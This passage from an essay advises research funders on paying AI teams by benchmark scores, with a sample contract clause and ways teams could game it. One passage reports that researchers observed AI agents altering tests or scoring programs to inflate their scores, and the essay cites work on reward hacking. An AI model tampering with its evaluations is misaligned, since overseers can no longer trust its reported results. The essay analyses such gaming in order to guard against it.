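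Fresh tasks prevent the contamination that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, but making them takes work. For TrojAI, Reese and colleagues put the computing time for one of the simpler models at 5 to 10 hours on a powerful processor, so 100 new test models took 500 to 1,000 hours. Tasks that arise naturally, such as newly reported software faults, take less work. Fresh tasks also have to resemble the work that the funder wants. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with six AI developers and 51 groups of customers. Moving from public to private tests brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened the gap on a few. This result fits Netflix's experience, though a simulation cannot prove that real markets behave this way.

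Secrecy also does not stop a team from training on tasks that resemble the hidden ones. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, studied contests in which developers can raise their rank with test-specific training. They proved that such contests generally have no stable outcome, because some developer can always do better by changing how much it trains. They propose that the tester train every model on the same practice tasks before testing it. Such training has diminishing returns, so developers gain little by adding more of their own. In one example, after 3,000 steps of training by the tester, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more to change the ranking. However, the tester must be able to retrain the models, which few companies allow, and the scores measure what a model can learn rather than how it performs as delivered.

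AI agents may also tamper with the test even if the team doesn't tell them to. NIST reports that METR researchers saw models try, often successfully, to raise their scores by changing the tests or the scoring program. So the tester should keep the scoring program on a machine that the agent cannot reach.

A cap on submissions is easy to impose, and TrojAI's limit of about two a day seems to have been enough. But researchers also need quick feedback, so a funder who limits submissions to the official test should publish plenty of practice tasks that teams can use as often as they like.

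### How payment should follow the score

Chicago's teachers cheated most for pupils just below the norm, for whom a few answers mattered most. Paying by the point avoids a threshold at which a few answers decide the whole payment. Suppose a team's true score is 68 percent and a million-dollar payment depends on scoring 70 percent. The team can expect about $180,000 from one try on 500 tasks, but about $860,000 from ten tries, each on a fresh set. If the funder instead pays $50,000 for each point between 60 and 80 percent, ten tries add only about $160,000, because the best of ten scores is on average about 3.2 points above the true score.

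Earlier work by Holmstrom and Milgrom also favours paying in proportion to results. Under their assumptions, when people can watch their results accumulate and adjust their effort as they go, the best contract pays a fixed amount plus a constant rate for the final result. But a funder who pays by the point also pays for partial progress, which may be useless. A pilot, for example, has no use for a warning system that usually works. Paying by the point can also keep a team refining an old method, whereas TrojAI's teams tried more experimental ones once they had passed. Capping the payment gives teams some of that freedom to experiment.

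Requiring a team to meet several conditions at once protects against improving one measure at the expense of another, such as reducing wrong answers by declining to answer. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) recommends widening the tests whenever a system gets new tools, because each tool brings new ways to go wrong. But each added condition also makes a good team more likely to fail by chance. With five independent conditions and a 90 percent chance of meeting each, a team meets all five only 59 percent of the time. The extra conditions should therefore be minimums that a good system meets easily, and only the main measure should determine the size of the payment.

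Extra checks for false claims work differently, because a false claim has to get past every one of them. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proves that if each of K independent checks catches a share s of false claims, the rate of gaming is at most

(1 − s)^K

With three checks that each catch half of false claims, the limit is one in eight. This result assumes that getting caught costs at least as much as the false claim would have earned. The checks also have to be independent, because two reviewers who rely on the same log file will miss the same false entry.

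At least one measure should have no payment attached, as with Chicago's retest. An unpaid measure can almost double the cost of testing, and if the funder uses it often, teams will start preparing for it too.

Paying for later use comes closest to what most funders want. On GitHub, AI tools inflated the amount of code far more than the number of finished releases. But use should decide only part of the payment, because it takes time to appear and a small team may run out of money while waiting. Use also depends on events the team doesn't control, such as Netflix's customers moving to streaming.

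### When the test wears out or somebody objects

The fast-rising scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a two-year contract may well outlast its test. The parties should agree at the start what will trigger a replacement test and how the tester will create it. If they leave this until later, each side will know which test would favour it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that the more depends on a score, the more companies gain by influencing the design of the test. South Korea's plan to agree on a "moving target" with the competing companies carries this risk. Teams should always keep the money they have already earned when a test is replaced.

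The funder should also compare the team's score with a baseline, the score that an ordinary model gets on the same tasks at the same time. The funder then pays for what the team added and not for general progress in AI. The team could still be unlucky if a rival releases a much better free model a week before the test. Letting the team build on such models, with enough notice to switch, reduces this risk.

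The Netflix Prize is a better model for handling disputes than South Korea's contest. Its rules settled ties by time of submission, gave the winner a week to hand over the source code, and limited the judges' check to whether that code could have produced the predictions. Netflix appointed two university professors as judges alongside two of its own engineers. In South Korea's contest, Motif was rejected, reportedly without being given reasons. Naming judges and giving written reasons takes little effort when the question is narrow, but is harder when experts judge a rival's whole strategy.

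### A clause for a million-dollar grant

Suppose a funder wants a system that repairs faults in public software and offers a team $1 million over about two years. The contract could say:

1. The funder pays $400,000 in equal quarterly instalments, whatever the scores.
2. After eighteen months, the team hands its system to a tester that the funder has chosen and pays. The tester runs it once on 1,000 faults that users report after the handover.
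3. The tester runs a baseline on the same faults with the same computing budget. The baseline is the best free model available one month before the handover, and the team may build on it.
4. The funder pays $15,000 for each percentage point by which the team's system beats the baseline, up to $300,000.
5. The funder makes the payment in term 4 only if software maintainers would accept at least 40 of 100 randomly chosen repairs that passed the automatic tests.
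6. The tester also runs both systems on 1,000 faults from other projects. If the team's lead is more than five points smaller there, the tester compares the systems once more on new projects drawn by lot. That result then decides the payment in term 4.
7. The funder pays $300 for each repair to a fault on its own list, up to $300,000, if maintainers accept the repair and it is still in place 90 days later. Each fault earns one payment.
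8. If the baseline solves more than 80 percent of the tasks, the tester repeats the comparison on harder tasks, chosen by a method that both sides approved at signing.
9. Either side may challenge a task within fourteen days. An arbitrator whom both sides named at signing decides and gives written reasons. If a task is faulty, the tester removes it from both systems' results.

The million does not include the cost of testing. The minimum in term 5 is deliberately low, so a system whose repairs maintainers would accept half the time has only about a 2 percent chance of falling below 40 out of 100. The amounts are illustrative, and a funder who cares less about test results could move money from term 4 to term 7.

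### Three attempts to game the clause

A team could submit the free model with a few changes that make it neither better nor worse, and hope for a lucky score. If the two versions get different results on a fifth of the tasks, the typical chance difference between their scores is about 1.4 points. Because the payment cannot fall below zero, the team would earn about $8,500 on average under term 4. It gets only one paid run, so it cannot keep trying. It could also use the free model to collect money under term 7, but the funder would get real repairs in return. The larger loss would be the $400,000 in fixed payments, which scoring cannot protect, so the funder would have to check before each instalment that the team was doing serious work.

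A more ambitious team could guess which projects the test will use and train its model on their old faults. Suppose this gives it a lead of 12 points on those projects, worth $180,000, but only 2 points elsewhere. The difference triggers another comparison under term 6, this time on new projects, and if the lead there is also about 2 points, the team gets about $30,000. An honest team with the same true lead everywhere would trigger the extra comparison by chance less than 1 percent of the time. If the funder cares only about the projects the team guessed, however, it should want the team to train on them, and it should delete term 6.

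The third attempt works. The team searches the funder's list for the easiest faults and corrects 1,000 spelling mistakes in error messages. Maintainers accept them all, nobody has a reason to undo them, and the team collects the full $300,000. It has broken no rule, but the serious faults remain. The funder could ask maintainers to price each fault by difficulty before the team sees the list, though this would take more of the maintainers' time. The team would then look for overpriced faults. A sensible funder would buy the first 50 repairs, see what it got, and keep the right to change the prices of the rest.

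### When not to pay on scores

The clause depends on maintainers being able to tell whether a repair is good and on users continuing to report new faults. Much research has no equivalent of either. If the unmeasured part of the work is essential, Holmstrom and Milgrom's result favours fixed pay, and a higher bonus makes things worse. For example, a team trying to explain why models deceive their users could raise its score on every existing deception test without explaining anything.

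Scores are also a poor basis for payment when researchers do not know how to raise them honestly. A bonus then mostly adds risk, and it gives researchers a reason to choose an easier question.

A test score is a poor milestone for rare dangers, because showing that a failure is rare enough can take millions of realistic test conversations. A smaller test would reward teams for results that reveal almost nothing about the danger. A funder would do better to pay people for each new failure they find, once an outsider confirms it.

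A sealed test is rarely worth its cost for a small grant. Making 1,000 fresh tasks and running the test could easily cost more than a $50,000 grant, and a cheaper test that the team runs itself has the same weakness as Gavi's first scheme. The funder can instead pay a fixed sum, ask experts to review the finished work, and publish any test results without tying payment to them. The researchers can then report a disappointing score without losing their next payment.
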